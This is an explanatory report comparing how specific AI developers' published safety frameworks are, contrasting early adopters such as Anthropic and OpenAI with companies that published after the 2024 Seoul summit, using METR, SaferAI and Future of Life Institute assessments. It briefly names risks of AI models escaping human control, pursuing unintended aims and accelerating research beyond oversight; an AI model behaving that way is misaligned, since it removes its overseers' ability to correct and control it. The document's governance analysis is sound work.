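# How specific are AI developers' safety frameworks? Early and late adopters compared

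## Safety frameworks, the Seoul commitments and the two groups of developers

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. The usual concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Companies give these documents various names, such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one.

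Each company writes its own safety framework, and the frameworks differ a good deal in specificity, meaning how well an outsider can tell from the text what the developer must do and, afterwards, whether it did it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have close ties to the AI safety community, published first. Most of the others followed after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies pledged to publish frameworks. Where a later framework promises less, the company may have lacked the staff, money, computing power or knowledge to promise more, or it may have been able to but preferred not to. Advice and funding can help in the first case but will do little in the second.

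### An if-then commitment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) contains a fairly simple example of a safety commitment, which METR reprints in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is what the same people could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI will not deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm.

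The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it needs stronger protections. The "then" half concerns safeguards, or measures that lower risk. Examples include blocking harmful requests and guarding the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it).

Even this short commitment leaves open several points that a framework may or may not settle. Someone has to test the model and decide how much effort to put into bringing out its full ability, which is called elicitation, because a weak test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. A person or body also has to judge whether the help is "meaningful" and whether the safeguards are "sufficient", and needs the power to hold up a release. Unless people outside the company can see the results, only the company knows whether the model crossed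 the threshold.

### What the signatories promised in Seoul

The governments of the UK and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024 as the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Nine of the 16 original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20. Signatories agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris that month, so the four newcomers had only days to do so.

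The full text has eight numbered paragraphs, and the policy archive AGORA keeps a copy. The first five deal with risk. Signatories commit to assessing risks across a model's life, including before deployment. They will set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They will describe how they plan to find and apply mitigations, and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. If mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They will also keep investing in their ability to do all this.

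In the sixth paragraph, signatories commit to internal accountability, including assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. Under the last two, they will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They will also explain how outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

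The Seoul commitments leave most decisions to the company. They do not list severe risks, so each signatory picks its own. It also chooses where to set its thresholds and what to base them on, which can be capabilities, risk estimates, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The commitments do not define "adequately mitigated". Signatories may continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold, so the company that wants to release a model also judges whether it can. Signatories must assign roles, but they do not have to give any particular person or body the power to stop a release. The commitments do not mention elicitation. A signatory need only explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", so it could in principle comply by explaining that they do not.

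One sentence near the end is stricter: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Together with the promise to stop, this is about as close as the signatories came to a common minimum. A company could honour the pledge with a short, fairly general document, as long as it included a threshold that an assessor could check and a commitment not to exceed it without adequate mitigation.

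Several published frameworks seem to fall short even of that. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework has none of the three. Omitting capability thresholds does not by itself break the pledge, since signatories may define thresholds in other ways, but omitting a commitment to halt is harder to excuse. All of these gaps are in frameworks published after the Seoul summit.

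### Who published, and who did not

The table lists the twelve publishers in rough order. The version dates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

| Developer | First framework | Version in force in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) |
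| OpenAI | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, just before the summit | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) |
| Naver | 2024, after the summit | AI Safety Framework |
| Magic | 2024, after the summit | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Meta | February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) |
| G42 | February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
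| Cohere | February 2025 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |

Seven of the twelve frameworks appeared around the Paris deadline. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, likewise found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. The pledge therefore probably got companies to publish. The timing is much weaker evidence that they thought hard about what they published, since companies writing to meet a deadline would probably do the least that would count.

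The right-hand column is already out of date for at least one company. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026, and the latest version in METR's *Published company policies* is 3.4. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, dated December 2025, so "Anthropic's framework" can now mean either document. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The two most detailed comparisons of frameworks, by METR and by the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, both use versions from 2025 or earlier, so their findings about Anthropic describe a text that is no longer in force.

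SaferAI's comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), also lists six signatories that published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones. The two additional companies are IBM and Samsung. Both have published other material about AI safety (the links that METR collected in March 2025 include a page from IBM's newsroom), but neither METR nor SaferAI counts them as having published a framework.

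The six names were still on SaferAI's list when it revised its text, some time after February 2026. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office may therefore now hold a Mistral framework that the public cannot read, which would satisfy the Code but not the Seoul commitment. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on much more than their frameworks.

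Stelling and colleagues also mention Alibaba and DeepSeek as developers that had neither signed in Seoul nor published a framework. This is no longer true of DeepSeek, which posted a risk management policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with the strongest models already available, according to a fuller report in Chinese, Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). A model in the lowest tier is weaker in the relevant area than the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). An internal ethics committee must approve any release of the weights of models in the upper two tiers.

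### Two groups, and some awkward members

Here, a safety-adjacent developer is one that had close ties to the AI safety community and a detailed framework by the time of the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind meet both conditions. (Google signed the Seoul commitments, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote the framework.) A late adopter is any developer that published its first framework after the summit. This group includes the other nine companies in the table and now DeepSeek. Doubtful cases are classified by publication date because anyone can check it, while the closeness of a company's ties is partly a matter of opinion.

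Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models, is the most doubtful case. It took advice from safety researchers and published a policy months before it signed the Seoul commitments, so it evidently wasn't reluctant to adopt one. Its ties alone could place it with the first three developers. But it published the policy after the summit, and Magic itself called the policy's capability levels "high-level, illustrative" and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models. It is therefore classed as a late adopter.

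SaferAI's founder said in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), that SaferAI co-wrote the safety framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is clearly a late adopter by date, but it came third of twelve in SaferAI's ranking, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI discloses its role in writing the framework. The result may suggest that late adopters lacked know-how, since G42 had outside help and ranked above several far richer companies. It may also be that SaferAI favors frameworks like the ones it would write. We cannot tell from the ranking which explanation is right, and G42 is a single case.

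Meta and xAI are awkward to classify for a different reason. They build leading models and are well funded, yet neither had published a framework before February 2025. The definition doesn't depend on how capable a company's models are, so both are late adopters, alongside much smaller companies such as Cohere. The group is so varied that an average across it would not mean much, but the variation can help explain why a framework is vague. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are unlikely to be short of staff or computing power, so a vague framework from one of them is more likely to reflect a choice than a lack of resources. At Cohere or Magic, either could be the cause.

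The three developers in the first group have much in common besides their ties. They are well funded, they build some of the strongest models, and they started early. Anthropic had been working with a published framework for 17 months when most of the late adopters published their first. A gap between the groups could therefore have several explanations, so comparisons among the late adopters will often be more informative.

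### What the law now asks of frameworks

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of computing work), but it is vague about how to meet them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives more detail, and signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code, as quoted by METR, defines as going beyond best practice. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic,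 Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, so it must show compliance with the Act in another way.

In the United States, the duties come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).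 Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a first for a state law. A loosely worded threshold could satisfy SB 53, which lets developers choose their approach to thresholds as long as they describe it, but fall short of the EU Code, which requires signatories to have measurable tiers.

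## What makes a commitment specific, and how frameworks score

Amazon writes in its safety framework that when tests show a model has crossed one of its critical capability thresholds, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards", as quoted by METR. The sentence would fit into most developers' frameworks. An outsider cannot tell from it what Amazon would do, or check later whether Amazon had done it, even though "will" sounds firmer than the "may" that other developers often use.

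A commitment is specific to the extent that it states what condition triggers it, how the developer will measure that condition, what the developer must then do, who must do it, and by when.

### Rewriting a vague commitment

Amazon's sentence names the development team, and the framework describes the thresholds elsewhere. But the sentence includes no measurement or deadline and leaves "appropriate safeguards" undefined. These gaps can be filled one at a time, using illustrative numbers.

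The first step is to make the condition more specific, using wording from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. That version had a threshold for models able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The commitment would then read: "If a model can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make a known biological weapon, the development team will apply appropriate safeguards." The reader now knows which ability matters, but "significantly" is still undefined.

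A measurement makes the commitment more specific. For example, the developer could run a trial in which some of these people use the model, others use only a search engine, and all attempt the same planning tasks. The model would cross the threshold if the first group succeeded at least twice as often as the second. Two assessors with the same results would then agree on whether the model had crossed it, unless the results were unclear, which happens quite often. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. So the commitment also needs a clause that covers unclear results.

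A developer could make the action specific by replacing "appropriate safeguards" with a promise to withhold the model until fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass its refusals succeed. SaferAI's researchers give such a limit as an example of a measurable standard, and found no framework that has one.

As for who, the development team presumably wants to release its model, so it would be better if someone else confirmed that the safeguards work. The last gap is the deadline, and a model already on sale needs one of its own. The whole commitment might then read:

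> Before releasing a model, and every six months afterwards, the developer will run a trial in which people with an undergraduate science degree attempt a fixed list of weapons-planning tasks. If those using the model succeed at least twice as often as those using only a search engine, or if the trial cannot rule this out, the developer will withhold the model until fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass its refusals succeed. The chief security officer must confirm this in writing. If the model is already on sale, the developer will withdraw it within seven days.

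This is much longer than the original, and a company lawyer would be much more likely to object to it. It may also be wrong. If the tasks turned out to be a poor guide to real danger, the developer would have to delay a harmless model or release a harmful one until it revised the text. Microsoft gives a similar reason for keeping its thresholds qualitative, saying they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of risk assessment is still evolving.

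Whether that is a good reason depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI distinguish two uses. A developer can use its framework to work out its own methods, in which case loose wording does little harm. Regulators and the public can also use the framework to hold the developer to account, which is hard to do if the wording is loose. Recent laws assume the second use. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the wording has to be specific enough for someone to identify a violation.

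### Strictness, breadth and follow-through

A specific commitment need not be strict. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's framework refers to more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both companies give numbers, so they are about equally specific on this point, but xAI is stricter because it counts much smaller disasters. A developer could also write a precise threshold but set it so high that a model would reach it only after becoming dangerous. Conversely, a promise never to release a dangerous model would be very strict but hardly specific.

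Specificity also doesn't depend on how many risks a framework covers. In METR's list, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covers five areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend). G42's framework covers two, biological threats and cyberattacks. An outsider may still find it easier to predict what G42 would do about either of its two risks than what Google DeepMind would do about any of its five.

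A developer may also fail to keep its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document that reports a model's test results), even though it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. Outsiders could identify the breach because the commitment was fairly specific. They could not have done so if xAI had promised only to be "appropriately transparent".

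*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates these qualities into seven criteria, each graded from A to F. "Credibility" is how likely a framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. "Feasibility" is how hard the commitments are to meet, and "compliance" is how likely the company is to meet them. "Transparency" includes whether outsiders can understand what the commitments entail, which is close to specificity. Because the grades are separate, a framework that requires very little could get an A for feasibility and an F for transparency.

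Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real frameworks, though. METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have compared real ones, but all three comparisons combine specificity with other factors.

### METR's count of elements

METR has the simplest method. In December 2025 it recorded which of nine elements appeared in each of the twelve frameworks then public. The frameworks of the three safety-adjacent developers contain all nine. The table shows the results for the nine late adopters.

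| Element | Late adopters that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 of 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 8 of 9 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 9 of 9 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 of 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 of 9 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Elicitation | 4 of 9 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
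| Timing and frequency of tests | 6 of 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 9 of 9 | – |
| Updates to the framework | 9 of 9 | – |

Elicitation is the rarest element, and Magic and xAI leave it out even though they set thresholds. Every framework includes accountability, but METR counts an intention to set up internal or external oversight, so this element is easy to include.

About half of the late adopters account for most of the missing elements. Cohere, Nvidia, Naver and xAI each have between four and six of the nine elements. Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine, as do the safety-adjacent developers, and Amazon lacks only one.

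The count shows only that a framework addresses a subject, not how specific its commitments are. METR credits Amazon with capability thresholds based on a passage about "appropriate safeguards", and gives xAI the same credit for a passage about thresholds that it "may utilize". METR's table is useful for finding frameworks that skip a subject, but it cannot distinguish Microsoft's framework from Anthropic's.

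### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues read the same twelve frameworks much more closely. They adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 criteria, which they grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a developer looks for and how. Risk analysis covers how much risk the developer will accept and the thresholds that put this into practice. Risk treatment covers safeguards, testing and monitoring. Risk governance covers who decides, who checks, and what the developer tells outsiders.

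Each criterion comes with a checklist. For example, one criterion requires the developer to state the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for partial treatment and 50% for moderate treatment. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. Wording that leaves the developer free not to act, such as "may" or "as appropriate", scores lower than a firm commitment. Some criteria within a dimension count for more than others.

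Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%, between a bare acknowledgement and partial treatment. These scores are low, but their distance from 100% does not mean very much because SaferAI chose a benchmark from industries that have managed serious risks for decades.

A more realistic yardstick is SaferAI's "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best treatment of each criterion found in any of the twelve. It comes to 54%, three times the median, though not every developer may have the resources to match the best of its peers. (The study's abstract gives 51%, apparently because it still uses a lower figure for risk analysis than the results do.)

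The following table averages SaferAI's scores by group. Google DeepMind has its own column because its scores differ greatly from those of the other two safety-adjacent developers.

| Dimension | Safety-adjacent developers | Late adopters | Google DeepMind alone | Best late adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 29% | 16% | 20% | G42, 24% |
| Risk identification | 27% | 13% | 22% | Meta, 23% |
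| Risk analysis | 23% | 15% | 21% | Meta, 27% |
| Risk treatment | 35% | 16% | 27% | Microsoft, 28% |
| Risk governance | 32% | 19% | 12% | G42, 38% |

The safety-adjacent developers are ahead in every dimension. The gap is widest in risk treatment, where Anthropic and OpenAI describe their safeguards in some detail and three late adopters (xAI, Magic and Naver) score 8% or less. It is narrowest in risk analysis, mainly because no developer does well there, and even the peer ceiling is 39%.

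xAI is a curious case. It scores 21% on risk analysis, level with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only 5% on risk treatment. In terms of the five questions, xAI tells its readers something about the condition and very little about the action. Microsoft is the other way round, with 13% on risk analysis and 28% on risk treatment. Two frameworks with similar totals (16% and 18%) can therefore be vague in quite different places.

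#### How far the groups overlap

The group averages hide differences between individual companies. G42 (24%) and Meta (21%) both score higher overall than Google DeepMind (20%), which is in the safety-adjacent group, and Microsoft and Amazon are just behind it with 18% each. In risk governance, Google DeepMind scores below seven of the nine late adopters.

In SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI lead, and every other company is some way behind. Google DeepMind started early and has close ties to the safety community, but evidently that was not enough to make its framework specific. The best provisions are more widely spread than the total scores suggest. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Every company outside those five is a late adopter.

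#### How much weight the scores can bear

Scoring involves judgement, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage is a "partial" or a "moderate" treatment. One researcher scored risk governance and another scored the rest. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. All four came from the same organisation, so their agreement is not an independent check. But SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone who doubts a score can check its basis.

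Ordinary disagreements over scoring could change the order in the middle of the table, but they are unlikely to erase the lead of the top two companies. As a rough estimate, if all 65 criteria had equal weight (they do not), moving one of them from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, while putting G42 ahead of OpenAI would take more than twenty, all in the same direction.

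Developers' rankings can depend on what an assessor chooses to score. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI assesses only the frameworks, and it found more explicit commitments in Meta's and more discretionary language in Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues explain that other assessments also cover areas such as safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind is stronger.

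Specificity is a property of the text, so reading only published text is much less of a problem here than in a study of how safe these companies are. There it would be a serious flaw, because a developer with careful internal procedures would score badly if its framework were terse, and a developer could score well on promises it ignores. A bigger difficulty here is that SaferAI's total includes qualities other than specificity. Risk identification partly rewards breadth, and risk governance includes points for the tone that senior leaders set. Risk analysis and risk treatment match the five questions most closely, and the gap between the groups is narrowest in one and widest in the other.

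SaferAI could score only companies that had published a framework, which makes the late adopters look better as a group. Apart from the three safety-adjacent developers, 17 companies signed the Seoul commitments, and eight of them had no framework to score. Giving those eight 0% would cut the average for the 17 to about 8%, half the figure in the table. A score of zero is harsh, since a company without a framework might have written a decent one. But the lower figure is probably a better measure of what the Seoul commitments produced.

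SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but any resulting bias in G42's score would have little effect on the group averages. Without G42, the late adopters' average falls from 16% to 15%, so if SaferAI scored G42 too generously, the true gap between the groups is slightly wider than the reported one. The overlap between the groups depends much more on G42, because without it Meta is the only late adopter that scores above Google DeepMind, by one percentage point.

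### The Future of Life Institute's grades

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that policy set required safeguards for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, so Anthropic's score may not apply to its newer policy.

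A more recent comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), grades safety frameworks separately. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and covers nine companies, only five of which had a framework at the time.

| Developer | Grade for safety framework | Text that the reviewers graded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) |
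| OpenAI | C+ | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | C | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | C- | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) and Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) |
| xAI | D | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None |
| DeepSeek | F | None |
| Mistral | F | None |

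All three safety-adjacent developers are ahead of both late adopters here, so the two groups no longer overlap as they did in SaferAI's results. But Google DeepMind leads Meta by only a third of a grade, and the comparison leaves out G42, Microsoft, Amazon and the other four late adopters in SaferAI's study. Google DeepMind and Meta had also both published new framework texts since SaferAI scored them. The order may have changed because of the new wording or because the judges were different, and it is impossible to tell which from the grades alone.

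The Future of Life Institute took the four indicators in its index from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind its own assessment. A panel of seven outside experts did the grading, though not every expert graded every subject. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged the results. The index is therefore a useful check on SaferAI's scoring, but not on its idea of what a good framework contains.

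The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, citing its definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and threat modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm). They credited Google DeepMind with matching its security measures to levels set out by RAND, a research organisation. They gave Meta credit for its threat modelling but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They criticised xAI for not naming anyone with the authority to decide. The reviewers also complained that thresholds across the industry are rarely quantitative, so the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

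Those remarks are mostly about specificity, but the grades also reflect other things. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no frameworks and still got a D-, partly because the reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI had published a framework and got only a D. Several reviewers also objected to the retreat from promises to pause development, which is a complaint about strictness.

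Anthropic still came first after it rewrote its policy and different judges scored it, so its lead does not seem to depend on version 2.2. However, the reviewers graded version 3.2, which is no longer in force. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, five weeks after the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

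## How concretely capability thresholds are defined

As the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted, few thresholds contain numbers. Thresholds can also be vague in other ways. For example, a developer may promise stronger protections once a model can help people make weapons, but not specify which people, which weapons, or what those people could do without the model.

### The parts of a threshold

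Thresholds for weapons are nearly always about uplift, the extra ability that someone gains by using a model. To define such a threshold concretely, a developer has to state who gets the help, what they are trying to do, what they could do without the model (the baseline), how much difference the model makes, and which test would show it.

It matters whose use of the model a threshold describes, because a model that explains routine laboratory technique may help a student a great deal and a virologist not at all. A model will usually reach thresholds for novices and experts at different times.

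The baseline is easier to overlook. Suppose that novices complete a dangerous task 5% of the time without AI, and that each year's best model adds five percentage points. After four years they succeed 25% of the time, five times as often as at the start, but a developer that compares each new model with those already on sale might never find a "significant" difference. Comparing every new model with a baseline from a fixed past date avoids this problem.

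The table sorts six developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons into these parts. Anthropic's wording is from version 3.4 of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) listed as current on 2 December. The rest comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and, for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42, the excerpts that METR collected in December 2025. Google DeepMind has since published version 3.1 of its framework. Where a developer has several levels, the table shows the one about the least skilled people. A dash means the threshold itself lacks that part, although the developer may give more detail elsewhere.

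| Developer and version | Who gets help | To do what | Baseline | How much help | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | – | "Significantly help" | – |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | – |
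| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out "reference scenarios" | A world without generative AI | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" | – |
| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex laboratory workflows | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI | "Substantially contribute" | Comparison with experts, "where possible" |
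| Microsoft (February 2025) | A low-skilled actor | Develop and deliver a known threat | Public information (implied by its lowest level) | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | – |
| G42 (February 2025) | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon | – | "Enabling", for example through detailed advice | – |

Amazon's February 2025 framework also has a CBRN weapons threshold, for models that could guide malicious actors in developing such weapons.

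All six developers in the table describe whom a model might help and what those people would be doing, but none gives a number for how much help is too much. Stelling and colleagues found a similar lack of precision across all twelve frameworks. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it will accept, and thresholds often relied on subjective words without measurable conditions.

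Google DeepMind's wording is the most ambitious in one respect, because it refers to expected harm, which combines the likelihood of an attack with the damage it would do. That is presumably what people ultimately care about. But nobody can observe expected harm directly, so an outsider would have to redo Google DeepMind's estimate, using the same scenarios and assumptions, to know whether a model had crossed the threshold.

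Small changes in wording can greatly change a threshold. In its first framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so a model might not have counted if a rival's model offered the same help. Under version 2, a model need only "substantially contribute", a lower bar that makes the rule stricter. Meta keeps "uniquely enable" only as one of the ways a model can reach the highest level, "critical".

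Developers can also avoid the adverbs by describing something a model either can or cannot do. Anthropic does this in its threshold for novel weapons, which it revised in May 2026. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to carry out the whole process, from designing the agent to releasing it. Footnotes define most of the other terms. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, there might be only hundreds of such specialists in the world, and the weapon would have to be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world with the best AI models of 2023.

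OpenAI's "Critical" level similarly includes the condition that a model connected to laboratory equipment can complete the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. An expert panel could at least try to give a yes or no answer on whether a model meets conditions like these. But they describe extreme abilities, so a developer that relied on them alone would be warned very late.

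The early developers' thresholds are not clearly more concrete than the later developers'. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is the most complete of those quoted, but for existing weapons, Meta's threshold has more of the parts than Anthropic's, and G42's is about as complete. Early and late adopters have also influenced each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for deciding which risks to track. For example, both companies require that a harm be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools.

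This matters for explaining the gaps between frameworks, because a threshold's wording is public and takes almost no effort to copy. Even if a small company can't run a trial with human volunteers, it can describe who it is worried about.

### Risk lists in place of thresholds

Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds in METR's comparison. All three list risks instead, and the lists differ quite a lot.

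Naver names loss of control and misuse as risks, and gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. METR says Naver has conditions for halting a deployment, so Naver has specified part of the "then" in an if-then commitment. But Naver does not state a level of capability, so an outsider cannot tell what it would have to find before halting a deployment.

Nvidia lists cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale unlawful discrimination as risks. It sorts models into risk categories according to their capabilities, their intended use and how autonomously they act, so a strong model in a narrow product could presumably end up in a lower category than a weaker one that acts by itself. This is a reasonable way to assess a product's overall risk, but it is less useful for weapons, because a malicious user will ignore the intended use.

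Cohere's list of risks covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code or text that leads to illegal discrimination. It does not include weapons of mass destruction. Capability thresholds are useful when a harm requires an ability that models may not have yet, so they would not make much sense for most of the listed harms. Even a weak model can write insecure code or treat job applicants unfairly.

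The threshold is missing because of which risks Cohere chose to cover, and that choice is what needs defending. The Seoul commitments allow it, but readers can't tell from Cohere's list what the company would do if one of its models turned out to be good at virology.

### Numbers that measure the danger

The best numerical threshold in any of these frameworks is probably OpenAI's for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it produces a generational improvement, like the step from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such progress took about twenty weeks in 2024. The faster pace must also be sustainable for several months.

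This number works because it measures speed, and OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its oversight practices can deal with them. At that pace, a safety team that had twenty weeks to study one generation of models would have four. The baseline is a fixed year, and outsiders could roughly estimate the pace from the models OpenAI releases, although they couldn't see the ones it doesn't. OpenAI also promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

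The threshold has weaknesses too. OpenAI calls it a "lagging indicator". If a new generation of models arrived every four weeks, three more would arrive during the three months needed to confirm that pace. OpenAI's earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", has no numerical definition. Someone also has to judge what counts as a generation.

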